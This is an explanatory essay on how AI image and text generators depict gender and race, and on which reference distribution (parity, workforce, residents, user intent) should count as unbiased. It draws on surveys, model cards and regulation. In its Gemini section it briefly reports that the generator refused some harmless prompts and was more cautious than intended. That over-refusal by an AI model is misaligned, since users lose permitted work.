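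On average, the shares people preferred followed the shares they believed to be real. In all six categories, the average preference differed significantly from an even split in the direction of the believed majority. For firefighters, kindergartners and thieves, it did not differ significantly from the average belief, but for chief executives, nurses and terrorists, it was closer to an even split than the average belief was. Women and men gave similar answers, as did people who scored low and high on a scale of sexist attitudes. Richter and colleagues conclude that users want images to reflect reality as they perceive it.

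The individual answers support a weaker conclusion than the averages do. For firefighters, the averages match partly because people who wanted a larger male majority offset those who wanted fewer men. For chief executives, 64% of participants wanted fewer men than they believed the job has. In a regression that controlled for the type of category, the share a participant preferred was only 4.5 points higher for each additional 10 points in the share they believed to be true.

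Richter and colleagues suggest that some of the mismatch may come from participants forgetting their earlier estimates. In about two thirds of the answers that kept the majority but changed its size, the difference was one person in ten. If these answers count as matches, about 60% of participants wanted what they believed to be real, and parity remains unpopular either way.

People's beliefs about the workforce can be wrong, so even a strong preference for images that match perceived reality would differ from a preference for images that match labour statistics. Participants thought women were 20% of chief executives and, on average, preferred images with about 34% women. The official figure is 33.0%, so matching the workforce would come close to what they preferred but not to what they believed. They thought women were 76% of nurses and preferred about 65%, while the official figure is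 87%, so matching the workforce would show a higher share of women than they either believed or preferred.

The experiment cannot show whether participants wanted the images to match the facts or their own impressions. To find out, researchers could tell half the participants the official figure before they choose. People who care about accuracy should then change their preferred share.

The results also cover only gender and one country, so they do not show what users want for race or age. Participants judged groups of ten, whereas many users ask for a picture of one person. Richter and colleagues say that preferences cannot settle what is ethically right, and that people might change their answers after thinking about the principles behind them.

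Klassert and colleagues collected human ratings in a different way on their BAFIS website. Visitors saw a prompt with up to four images from each of two generators and voted on which did better on bias, or declared a tie or both bad. The researchers defined bias by how the mix of genders and ethnicities compares with society's expectations. From 459 comparisons, they calculated Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which

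P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

DALL·E 3 came first with 1114 points and Midjourney v6.1 second with 1024, so DALL·E 3 should win about 63% of their decided contests. DALL·E 3 was also the closest of the five generators to equal shares by gender. With English prompts, however, Midjourney led 1061 to 1050, practically a tie.

BAFIS voters favoured the generator closest to parity, while only 5% of Richter's participants chose parity. These results may be compatible, because people can consider an even mix less biased and still find an uneven one more appropriate for a picture of firefighters. The votes may also have had more to do with ethnicity than gender. A single vote covered both attributes, and fewer than half of DALL·E 3's faces looked White, compared with 68% to 97% for the other generators. FLUX.1-dev had an almost equal gender split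 with direct English prompts, yet it came fourth.

Four images are also too few to judge a distribution. A generator that draws women and men with equal probability will show four people of the same gender one time in eight. The ratings therefore measure how people react to small sets. This is useful for a product that displays four images at a time, but the ratings can't establish what proportions people want across many images.

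Researchers can also ask users what they imagine before showing them any output. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), 17 people described or sketched what they pictured for prompts such as "a photo of a French person", and then looked at generated images. This comes closer to measuring what a user expects from a particular prompt. But the first image that comes to mind may be a stereotype that the person would not defend.

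### Letting someone set the target

If the user's intent is unclear, a system can let the user choose a distribution, as Nizam and Davis's system does. For example, when a user wants doctors to match US statistics, GPT-4o looks up the demographic shares and gives its sources and a confidence score.

Nizam and Davis score the result by adding up the squared gaps between the output and the target:

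error = Σ<sub>a</sub> (*q*(*a*) − *p*(*a*))²,

where *q* is the output distribution and *p* the chosen target. With equal shares of light, medium and dark skin as the target, images with only one skin tone would score 0.667. Their main experiment used 36 prompts and 6,600 images. For high-status occupations, the error fell from 0.179 to 0.023, which is roughly what shares of 23%, 33% and 44% would give. Across all occupations it fell from 0.129 to 0.030, compared with 0.086 for Fair Diffusion.

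These scores apply only to targets defined by skin tone. Labour and population statistics count people by race or ethnicity, and Nizam and Davis do not try to infer race from a picture. If a user chooses US statistics, the system can record the target and show how skin tones changed, but it cannot score whether the images matched the target. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that the language model may also supply the wrong statistics.

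The developer selects the distribution for users who never open the settings. When GPT-4o finds no reliable figures, for example for "a smiling person", the system uses equal shares of six skin types unless the user specifies something else. A user could also assign every image to one group. Nizam and Davis tested such targets to see how well their system follows instructions, and they warn that people could use the system to exclude others.

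Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, instead retrain the model towards a "desired distribution" of gender by profession, which can be either equal or taken from the real world. They applied their method to three masked language models, which fill in missing words, and two models that write text one word after another. Their measure of bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the desired one, usually written as

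*D* = Σ<sub>a</sub> *q*(*a*) ln(*q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)).

A model whose nurses were 50% women would score 0 if the desired distribution were equal shares and 0.40 if it were a workforce with 87% women. Shrestha and Srinivasan report that their training effectively moves models towards the desired distribution. In their method, whoever trains the model chooses that distribution once for all its users, whereas Nizam and Davis let each user choose.

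### Serving expectations and overriding them

One objection to using intent as the standard is that a generator could satisfy each user and still reinforce stereotypes across millions of them. How serious this is depends on what the generator would otherwise produce. If every participant in Richter's study received their preferred mix of chief executives, about 66% of the people shown would be men. That is far less skewed than the output of DALL·E 2, which showed almost no women in that role, but men would still be the majority.

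The problem is harder to see when each user requests a single picture. A million people might each ask for "a boss" and be equally happy with a woman or a man. A generator that always returns a man would give each of them an acceptable picture, but none of the million pictures would show a woman. These users would be just as happy if the generator varied the gender, but someone would still have to decide what share of the pictures should show women.

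People other than the user also see the pictures. A teacher may generate one for a worksheet that 30 pupils will read, and a company may put one in an advertisement. If repeated exposure affects what viewers consider normal, they have a stake in the result, as does the person who typed the prompt. One could answer that editors and teachers have always chosen illustrations and can take responsibility for these too. That answer is more convincing when they chose the image deliberately than when they accepted the first one without thinking about who was in it.

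The main reply to the objection is that overriding users' expectations imposes the developer's values on them. Richter and colleagues warn that systems that consistently depart from what users find appropriate may nudge them away from their own standards, and that attempts to educate users may provoke a backlash. This reply is strongest when the user has stated an attribute or the context clearly implies it, because the system would then not be following a clear request.

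It is weaker when the prompt leaves the attribute open. A user who asks for "a boss" and gets a woman may be surprised, but the picture contradicts nothing in the prompt. The generator also has to show somebody, so following the most common expectation imposes it on people who don't share it. In Richter's study, that would include most of the people asked about chief executives, because they wanted fewer men than they believed hold the job.

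Offering alternatives can reduce the conflict. Wang and colleagues point to Google Translate, which renders the gender-neutral Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" as both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor", so the user decides. An image generator could show several different people before producing the final picture. But two genders, four racial groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, so if the screen shows four images, the developer still has to decide which four appear. Richter and colleagues accept that designers may put an ideal above users' preferences, but ask designers to state openly which values they are applying.

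## Which standard have developers and governments used?

In 2022 OpenAI named the world's population as the standard for the people in its generated images. OpenAI's later documents and Google's set a goal of showing a variety of people but don't specify what share each group should have. The US rules on federal purchases of AI and the European Union's AI Act don't specify shares either.

### Two baselines for DALL·E 2

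In July 2022, OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 so that its images would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The change applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". Taken literally, this makes the world's resident population the reference, so about half of the generated firefighters would be women, and about 11% would be White according to the rough world distribution in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*.

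OpenAI probably didn't mean to match those figures. The only result in OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* is that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. A rise from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60% would fit that result, and a generator that showed every race in equal shares might have done just as well.

OpenAI used a different standard for DALL·E 2's training data, as it explained in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. It removed violent and sexual images before training. To test the filters, it trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the one trained on filtered data produced men almost exclusively. OpenAI suspected that the filters had removed more images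 of women, partly because the data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often.

In the captions, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That change seems too small to make nearly every chief executive a man. The filters may have affected business pictures much more than others, or the model may have exaggerated the shift in its data.

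To undo the shift, OpenAI gave some images more weight in training. A classifier estimated whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and the weight was

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set therefore counted four times. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI's target was the unfiltered data, which already led models to generate mostly male chief executives, and it treated the bias in that data as a separate problem. A generator could match this target perfectly and still be far from the demographics of the world's population.

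### Rewritten prompts in DALL·E 3

With DALL·E 3, OpenAI moved the correction into the prompt. ChatGPT rewrote short requests as longer ones, and OpenAI instructed it to describe more varied people when the request did not specify who they were. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the generator's tests and safeguards, explains that OpenAI did this because the people in images from an early trial were mainly white, young and female.

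OpenAI no longer claimed to match the world's population. It warned that its choice might not fit the demographic makeup of "every, or even any" particular culture or region. Its published scores measure how well the system followed OpenAI's guidelines for rewriting prompts, and they are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0. The score rose to 77.1 when a second language model rewrote the prompt again, but OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 to keep the system fast and simple. Early versions rewrote too much, sometimes adding people to scenes or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human.

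Small differences in wording determined whether the correction applied. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) examined the rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 used in March and April 2024. The rewritten prompt for "a group of rich people" specified a diverse group, and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some variety. The rewritten prompt for "rich people" did not mention diversity, and the images generally lacked it. For "a successful person", none of the rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, and all 20 images showed someone who looked young, white and male.

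This pattern fits OpenAI's stated aim in the system card, which is to show more diverse groups when the prompt doesn't specify who is in them. An instruction to mix the people within a picture has no effect on pictures of one person, because those can only show variety across many images.

### Why Gemini produced diverse Nazi-era soldiers

In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated racially diverse soldiers when users asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era. It also added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

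Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

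Google had applied a rule meant for underspecified prompts to prompts whose context already determined the answer. Raghavan made the same distinction, writing that people who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for a specific historical setting should get an accurate response.

Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. He didn't say what mix of football players Google wanted, so the reference distribution is clear from his account only for prompts where context gives the answer. Baum and Villasenor note that Meta's image generator, Imagine, also drew criticism for showing racially diverse Founding Fathers.

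### Google's tests of Imagen 3

Google began to restore images of people in August 2024, using a newer generator. The generator's technical report, *Imagen 3* (2024), describes a test in which staff outside the development team generated 100 images for each of 140 professions. Among the images where a classifier could confidently identify the person's gender, 36% showed people who looked female, up from 30% for Imagen 2. The share with one of the three lightest skin tones on a ten-tone scale fell from 71% to 59%. Of the people who looked female, 86% appeared to be under 35, compared with 60% of those who looked male.

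Google calls these changes improvements but names no reference distribution for them. It wanted the images to reflect that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse. It also saw a problem with tests that contain equal numbers of stereotypically female and male prompts. In such a test, opposite stereotypes can cancel out, as they nearly did for Runway's Gen-4.

To catch this, Google also counted the prompts for which every image fell into the same category. For gender, that fraction dropped from 50% to 15%, even though the overall share of people who looked male fell only from 67% to 63%. More prompts therefore produced both genders, but the count doesn't measure how evenly, because a single man among many nurses is enough to keep a prompt out of it.

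Google examined historically and culturally defined groups as well. It reports that the images matched what users would expect, but gives no score.

### OpenAI's 2025 evaluation of 4o image generation

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains the company's most detailed published figures on demographics. It covers 4o image generation, which OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025 and later sold to developers as GPT Image 1. OpenAI tested the generator with prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It ran the same tests on DALL·E 3.

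| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Male, single people | 86% | 79% |
| Male, groups | 61% | 56% |
| White, single people | 90% | 67% |
| White, groups | 81% | 64% |
| Gender entropy, single people | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Gender entropy, groups | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Prompts for single people with more than one gender in 20 samples | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts for single people with more than one race in 20 samples | 52% | 85% |

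DALL·E 3's 86% is surprising because its system card described the default images as disproportionately female. The two findings could both be accurate, since the system card drew on requests from trial users, the 2025 test used a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI had changed how ChatGPT rewrote prompts in between.

The overall share of men makes 4o image generation look more varied than it was for a typical prompt. If every prompt had produced 79% men, the entropy would have been 0.74, and about 99% of the prompts would have shown both genders in 20 samples. The actual entropy was 0.27, equivalent to a split of about 95 to 5, and 46% of the prompts showed both genders. Many prompts must therefore have returned the same gender nearly every time.

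Even the 46% figure overstates balance, because one exception in 20 images is enough to count. A generator that drew men 95% of the time for a prompt would still produce at least one woman in 64% of 20-image tests.

OpenAI writes that its data does not imply a single "correct" or ideal balance of gender or race, but it treats higher entropy as progress and plans to increase it further. Entropy is highest when all groups have equal shares, so a team that uses it as its main measure moves towards parity even if it hasn't adopted parity as a target. OpenAI doesn't expect its models to reach either extreme of entropy, but it doesn't say when a further increase would stop being an improvement.

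The share of Black people among single figures rose from 0% to 19% and the white share fell, which increased the entropy. But the East Asian share fell from 7% to 2%, and only 2% of the figures looked Indian, although China and India each have more than a sixth of the world's people. Measured against the world's population, the reference OpenAI had named in 2022, the new generator was closer for white people and further away for East Asians.

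OpenAI has a different long-term goal, which is to make images from underspecified prompts "more localized to any one user's particular location". That suggests using a local population as the reference, which in many places would conflict with maximizing entropy. For example, China's population is about 91% Han Chinese. With two categories, Han and everyone else, a generator that matched this population would have an entropy of 0.44, while one that depicted equal numbers from both would score 1.

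Localisation also requires deciding whose location counts. Baum and Villasenor argue that a realistic street scene in Reykjavik or Tokyo should match that city's ethnic mix, so the relevant location is the place in the picture. A user in Brazil who asks for a street in Tokyo presumably wants Tokyo's mix too. But if the user asks only for "a doctor", the prompt names no place, and the user's own location is at least a plausible guess. The developer would still have to decide whether to match the country's residents or its doctors.

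OpenAI separately tested for the kind of failure that had embarrassed Google. It used prompts such as "the founding fathers" and "a stereotypical Indian person", for which it expected no variation. The attributes matched its expectations in 97% of cases for 4o image generation and 92% for DALL·E 3. When a user explicitly requests a different race or gender, OpenAI wants the model to comply even if the result is historically wrong.

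DALL·E 3 scored only about 65% for race on Wan and colleagues' historical events. The scoring differed, and many of those events were probably less familiar than the founding of the United States. A score near 100% on famous cases is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on obscure ones.

Variation improves the score in OpenAI's main test and lowers it in the historical test. Someone has to assign each prompt to one of the two tests, and a prompt such as "an office worker in Tokyo" fits neither.

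### What more recent model cards report

OpenAI has since published less about demographics. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, contain no demographic results. Both describe tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden content, all of which a generator could pass even if it drew only white men as doctors. The September card breaks the results down into categories such as sexual images, hate, violence and self-harm.

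Because of these omissions, outsiders cannot tell from the cards whether Images 2.5 still shows mostly men, or whether OpenAI has made any progress on localisation. OpenAI may still be testing for both.

Google's cards changed similarly. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says specialised teams evaluated representation but, unlike the Imagen 3 report, gives no figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and the card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) contain no demographic results either. Both promote the models' ability to produce "historically accurate scenes". For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google lists automatic ratings of factual accuracy and of variety in artistic style, but not of variety among people.

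### The US order on "woke AI"

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It covers only what federal agencies may buy, so companies can still sell other models to the public. One reason it gives is that a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, when users asked for images. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Gemini.

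Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, giving priority to historical accuracy. They must also be neutral and not favour ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

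The order's requirement of historical accuracy gives the same answer for the Founding Fathers as OpenAI's historical test. It doesn't settle what an invented chief executive should look like, because showing a woman in that role misstates no fact. The order also objects to manipulating how a model represents race and sex, but it gives no baseline for recognising manipulation. If the baseline is the model's uncorrected output, any adjustment might count as manipulation. That includes an adjustment that brings the output closer to labour statistics, which a developer might need to make if the baseline is the workforce.

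It is also unclear whether the order covers image generators. The problems it cites involve images, but it defines the models it covers as those that generate responses in natural language. A chatbot that writes prompts for an image generator fits that definition better than the generator does.

The White House budget office issued guidance to agencies in memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts and obtain several items from vendors, including an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. The memorandum does not set demographic shares or a maximum distance from a reference distribution.

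This approach relies on what vendors disclose, and an agency would learn little from the standard cards about how an image generator depicts people. It could at least have learned from OpenAI's 2025 addendum how often the generator drew men and white people. Agencies can ask for further evaluations, but they would then have to choose a reference distribution themselves.

### The EU AI Act and THUMB cards

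The EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by its use. For high-risk uses, such as hiring, providers must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the data must represent the people affected well enough for the system's purpose. These duties apply to data rather than to generated people. The Act does not require that half of the engineers a model depicts be women, or that the share of women match the workforce.

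The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. It also requires providers of image generators to mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect. But in AlDahoul's experiment, labeling images as AI-generated didn't change how they affected viewers.

The Act therefore leaves auditors to decide what to measure. In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a form called a THUMB card to help auditors match tests of gender bias to the Act's risk levels. A card records where people will use the generator, how bias might appear there, an example of harm, the harms to investigate, and which measures to use. In their examples, images for police investigations are high risk, public health and media images are limited risk, and educational and creative images are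 minimal risk.

The police example shows why an audit should consider how a model is used. If a witness describes a suspect without mentioning gender, a generator that makes the suspect a man could send investigators after the wrong person. Matching the generator's outputs to crime statistics or equal shares would not make that guess safe. A better system would ask the witness or leave the detail out. Inventing a single character's gender in a storybook does no such harm.

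The Act's risk levels fit image generators less neatly. The Act lists particular police uses as high risk but doesn't expressly include making a picture of a suspect, so a company could dispute a high-risk classification. The duty to mark generated images also applies to generators used for teaching or art, so it is hard to separate limited from minimal risk by subject alone.

Luna and colleagues also compiled 38 ways of measuring gender bias from research published between 2023 and 2025. Going by their descriptions, five compare the output with equal shares and four with real-world shares. Seven compare the results for women and men directly, so an even split usually scores best, and two use a reference or target chosen separately. Most of the remaining methods measure something else, such as how often a filter flags images of each gender as sexual.

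They present this catalogue as a guide rather than a ranking, and they say a poor score is a reason to investigate a harm but doesn't prove one. But their advice on reference distributions is inconsistent. They write that comparisons with real-world data are better suited to high-risk uses, yet they also recommend these comparisons for educational and creative images, alongside measures that reward equal shares.

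None of the card's five parts requires the auditor to name a reference or say how close a match to it is acceptable. Two auditors of the same textbook illustrations could therefore both fill in the card correctly and reach opposite verdicts if one used the US workforce as the reference and the other used parity.

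## Can any distribution be justified as the unbiased one?

Nobody has shown that one distribution is unbiased for every prompt and purpose. Zheng and colleagues come closest to justifying a particular target, but only for one declared purpose and from premises a reader may reject. For ordinary fiction set in a present-day country, they conclude that the target should be the country's resident population, whatever the job in the prompt.

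### Four choices behind a target

Zheng and colleagues divide the task of constructing a target distribution into four choices. An evaluator who cannot defend every one of them should report no target.

The evaluator first states what the outputs distribute and for what purpose. A single invented engineer can't be a mistake, so the evaluator assesses how often repeated outputs show each group in the role. Zheng and colleagues describe the good at stake as the possibility of appearing as an engineer in the society named in the prompt. This differs from access to the job, since a story about a woman engineer doesn't give anyone a job. Zheng and colleagues don't prompt for historical reconstruction, a simulated workforce or material for a particular audience, so they assess the texts as depictions of contemporary society.

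The evaluator then has to decide whose representation counts, which means naming a population, stating what makes someone a member, and explaining why it would matter if the outputs left some members out. Accurate data alone don't justify a target. A tally of how films and newspapers have portrayed a country's people might cover the same population as the census, but a model that matched it would repeat the choices of past editors and directors. Anyone who proposes that tally as a target has to defend repeating those choices.

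An evaluator who decides to count residents also needs a rule for how much weight each one gets, and must then choose data and categories. Zheng and colleagues use resident populations as a stand-in for the public, and they acknowledge that residence can differ from citizenship or cultural belonging. Some of their figures on sexual orientation cover only adults or people over 15. They calculated no target where the data did not support a comparison, as for race in India or religion in China. Poor data would make the target wrong, but it would not weaken the reasons for counting residents.

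### Residents or job-holders

The prompt "a nurse in the United States" names a place and a job, and official statistics describe both the country's residents and its nurses. Zheng and colleagues use the residents as the reference population. They take the place to identify the society that the text depicts, and the job to describe only what the character does there. They hold that anyone who treats a group living in that society as out of place in the job must justify doing so. They adopt this view as a premise and don't claim that it follows from the wording of the prompt.

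Zheng and colleagues do not count current job-holders for this purpose. Using the workforce's shares as a target would mean aiming to reproduce the results of past schooling and hiring, both fair and unfair. An evaluator could adopt that aim without approving of the causes, but would have to defend it separately. Zheng and colleagues accept the workforce reference if the declared purpose is to reflect the workforce accurately.

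They acknowledge that the census also reflects injustice, through the histories of borders, migration and citizenship laws, so an unjust history alone can't disqualify the workforce figures. They prefer residents because people belong to the society whether or not they ever get the job, but join the workforce only by getting it.

This explains why job-holders may be too narrow a group, but it doesn't show that all residents are the right one. About a fifth of US residents are children, so matching all residents would make about a fifth of generated firefighters under 18, which nobody wants. Zheng and colleagues tested only gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, so this problem doesn't arise in their results. Their method could also handle age, because it allows unequal weights when people differ in a relevant way, as adults and children do here.

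Other jobs have their own conditions. A Catholic priest has to be a Catholic man, so the general population is the wrong reference for a priest's gender or religion. The reference could also include only the people qualified for a job, or only those who might plausibly enter it. Zheng and colleagues allow for such a target but say it would need a separate defence. For most jobs, counting only adults would barely change the reference for gender, but it could matter more for race or religion, because some groups are younger than others.

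### Equal weight for firefighters and nurses

To divide the weight, Zheng and colleagues start from a presumption of equality, under which people count equally unless someone can defend a reason for treating them differently. Suppose a country has *n* residents, each with weight *w*, and *n*<sub>a</sub> of them belong to group *a*. The group's target share is

*p*(*a*) = *w* *n*<sub>a</sub> / (*w* *n*) = *n*<sub>a</sub> / *n*,

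which is simply its share of the population. The job does not appear in the formula, so the target is the same for every occupation. Rejecting the workforce reference would not have been enough to reach this result. An evaluator could count all residents and still give extra weight to members of groups that a profession had excluded.

In the United States, the rule gives a target of 49.8% women for both firefighters and nurses. In the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown used, women are 8% of firefighters and 87% of nurses. A model that matched those statistics would be 42 percentage points below the target for firefighters and 37 points above it for nurses. An auditor who pooled equal numbers of firefighters and nurses would find 47.5% women and miss both gaps.

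Many people will find it odd for half of all firefighters to be women, and participants in Richter and colleagues' survey preferred a large male majority on average. The same rule makes half of the nurses men, which reduces the number of women shown. Someone who accepts the target for firefighters but not for nurses probably has a different aim, such as making up for the exclusion of women. That aim may be defensible, but it is not the same as giving each resident equal weight.

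### The case for the workforce

The best argument for the workforce reference is that if people use generators to find out what the world looks like, a set of firefighters that is half women misinforms them. Richter and colleagues use a distinction by Owain Evans and co-authors, who call an AI system truthful when its output corresponds to facts about the world and honest when its output reflects what the system has learned. A model trained mostly on pictures of male firefighters could be honest in reproducing that skew and still be untruthful about the real share of women. Fairness is a further standard that may conflict with both.

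A person's job is also evidence about their demographics, and the resident reference leaves it out. Someone who knows only that a person is a US nurse should put the probability that the person is a woman at about 87%. Guessing 50% would ignore that evidence, and a supporter of the workforce reference can ask why a model should do so.

Zheng and colleagues would answer that a model inventing a nurse isn't guessing about a real person. A story can describe nursing accurately whatever the nurse's gender. Hellström and colleagues use "historical bias" for cases where even perfectly measured data lead a model to produce unwanted results. On that view, the accuracy of the labour statistics doesn't settle whether a model should reproduce them.

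Someone who favors the workforce as the reference distribution can reply that a set of pictures may mislead even when no single picture is false. A hundred pictures captioned "US firefighters today" would wrongly suggest that half of US firefighters are women if 50 of them showed women. The same pictures scattered through a hundred unrelated stories would suggest much less about proportions. The argument from truthfulness is therefore strong when viewers take the outputs as a sample of real workers, but weak when they see one character at a time in a story.

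For simulations, it is hard to dispute using the workforce as the reference. Suppose a hospital planner generates 1,000 US nurses to estimate how many might need maternity leave. The workforce reference gives 870 women and the resident reference gives 498, so using residents would make the estimate about 43% too low. The resident reference would cause a similar problem for a teacher who asks pupils to work out from generated examples which jobs are mostly male. Zheng and colleagues do not object to the workforce reference for such uses.

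People still disagree about which reference should be the default when the user gives no purpose. A planner who needs realistic staff can ask for them, which counts in favour of using residents as the default. But a planner who doesn't know about the default won't think to ask, and may never notice the error. Supporters of the resident reference can respond that showing mostly men in mostly male jobs risks discouraging women from those jobs. The experiments on how images affect viewers haven't compared these two references.

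### From distance to unfairness

Zheng and colleagues say that calling a model unfair requires two premises beyond the finding that its output is far from their target.

One contestable premise is that a model is less fair the further its long-run output lies from the correct target. With a target of 49.8% women, a model that writes 30% women gets nearly the same score as one that writes 70%, so anyone who thinks it worse to underrepresent women than men will reject the premise. The score also doesn't depend on how often a model states the attribute, so a model that mentions religion in every story scores the same as one that mentions it in a tenth of them, provided each religion's share of the mentions is the same.

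The other premise is that the distance in the benchmark is close to the distance that matters:

*d*(observed output, census target) ≈ *d*(long-run output, fully justified target).

The two sides can differ because Zheng and colleagues use a sample of outputs to represent the model's long-run behaviour, census figures to represent the public, and the targets they considered to represent every target that someone might defend. They show that sampling error is far too small to explain their results. Better population data could reduce errors in measuring the public, but more generated texts could not.

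They leave the premise unproved because they compared only two populations, residents and job-holders, and two ways of assigning weight, equally to people or equally to categories. To prove it, they would have to show that no other combination is better justified. They also leave open whether a single correct target exists even for the purpose they declared.

If several targets are defensible, the disagreement between them limits how far the verdict can change. Let *D* be the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike the divergence itself, *D* obeys the triangle inequality, so going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. For any output *q* and any two targets *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub>,

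|*D*(*q*, *P*<sub>1</sub>) − *D*(*q*, *P*<sub>2</sub>)| ≤ *D*(*P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub>).

For gender in the United States, the distance between the resident and workforce references is about 0.15 for chief executives, 0.35 for nurses and 0.41 for firefighters, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing between these references can therefore change a model's score much more for firefighters than for chief executives.

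Even a fully stated target can serve its author's interests. A company whose model matches the workforce could declare, after seeing the results, that matching the workforce was the purpose. Zheng and colleagues admit that publishing the purpose does not prevent this, though it lets critics challenge the choice. The user-declared targets of Nizam and Davis have the same weakness.

### Does past injustice decide the matter?

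In the dispute over the workforce, people often appeal to injustice as if an unjust history were enough to show that groups should get equal treatment now. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) test that idea for decisions about real people. They use "statistical parity" to mean equal rates of a favourable decision across groups, as in the earlier hiring example.

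Hertweck and colleagues trace how groups can come to differ. People are born with some potential, and upbringing, schooling and money affect which abilities they develop. Hertweck and colleagues call this effect "life's bias", which may be just or unjust. Employers then measure those abilities imperfectly and base decisions on the measurements. A natural rule is that, if groups have equal potential at birth, statistical parity is required when, and only when, injustice or faulty measurement has made them unequal.

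To show that unjust causes are not sufficient, they imagine a group that discrimination has left poor and living near chemical factories, where pollution makes a severe disorder more common. A perfectly accurate test identifies which fetuses will have the disorder, and a therapy prevents it but causes recurring migraines. Suppose the disorder affects 20 of 1,000 pregnancies in this group and 10 of 1,000 in the other. Equal treatment rates would mean either leaving ten children ill or giving ten healthy ones migraines with no benefit. Nobody gains from that, so accurate treatment is fair even though an injustice caused the difference in rates.

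Their other example involves inequality without an unjust cause. Drones rescue people from a flood, and they save more lives where the population is dense. One group lives mostly in the city and another mostly in the suburbs because of mild preferences about neighbours. If the drones maximise the number of lives saved, people in the city group have ten times the suburban group's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances even so. They regard this example as less decisive than the therapy example, and accept a compromise between equal chances and the number of people saved.

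They conclude that one must also ask who gains or loses from a decision. Knowing whether the fire service discriminates is therefore not enough to accept or reject its workforce as the reference for generated firefighters. An evaluator would also need to know how the pictures affect the people who see them and the groups they show. Zheng and colleagues draw on this work only as an analogy, because an invented firefighter cannot gain or lose anything.

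### Fair chances and substantive fairness

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a more general test. An evaluator has to name the harm or benefit, the factors that should make no difference to who gets it, and the factors that may justify a difference. They call these last two morally arbitrary and morally decisive. A system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive factors have the same chances of benefit or harm, whatever their arbitrary ones:

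*F*(*b* | *s*, *d*) = *F*(*b* | *s*′, *d*).

Here *F* is the distribution of the benefit *b*, *d* describes the decisive factors, and *s* and *s*′ are any two values of the arbitrary factors.

Suppose a country has a million residents, half of them women, and 1,000 engineers, of whom 160 are women. A model generates 100 pictures of engineers, and we treat each picture as a small benefit to the people it represents. If being an engineer is the decisive factor, every real engineer should have the same chance of being represented, and about 16 of the pictures should show women. If only residence matters, about 50 should. Both results satisfy the formula, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not settle such disagreements, because the choice of decisive factors depends on what the system is for.

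Their test is still useful for finding a benchmark's unstated assumptions. They apply it to three measures of stereotyping in text and find that all three rest on the assumption that every group deserves identical treatment, with no decisive factors. One measure scores the emotional tone of stories about different occupations, and would count a difference in tone as a problem even where the work itself might explain it.

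They also want evaluators to justify a threshold at which a difference becomes serious. A chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time might be acceptable as a general assistant but not as a mental health service. By the same reasoning, a five-point shortfall in the share of engineers who are women might be trivial in a collection of stock photographs but serious in a national careers campaign.

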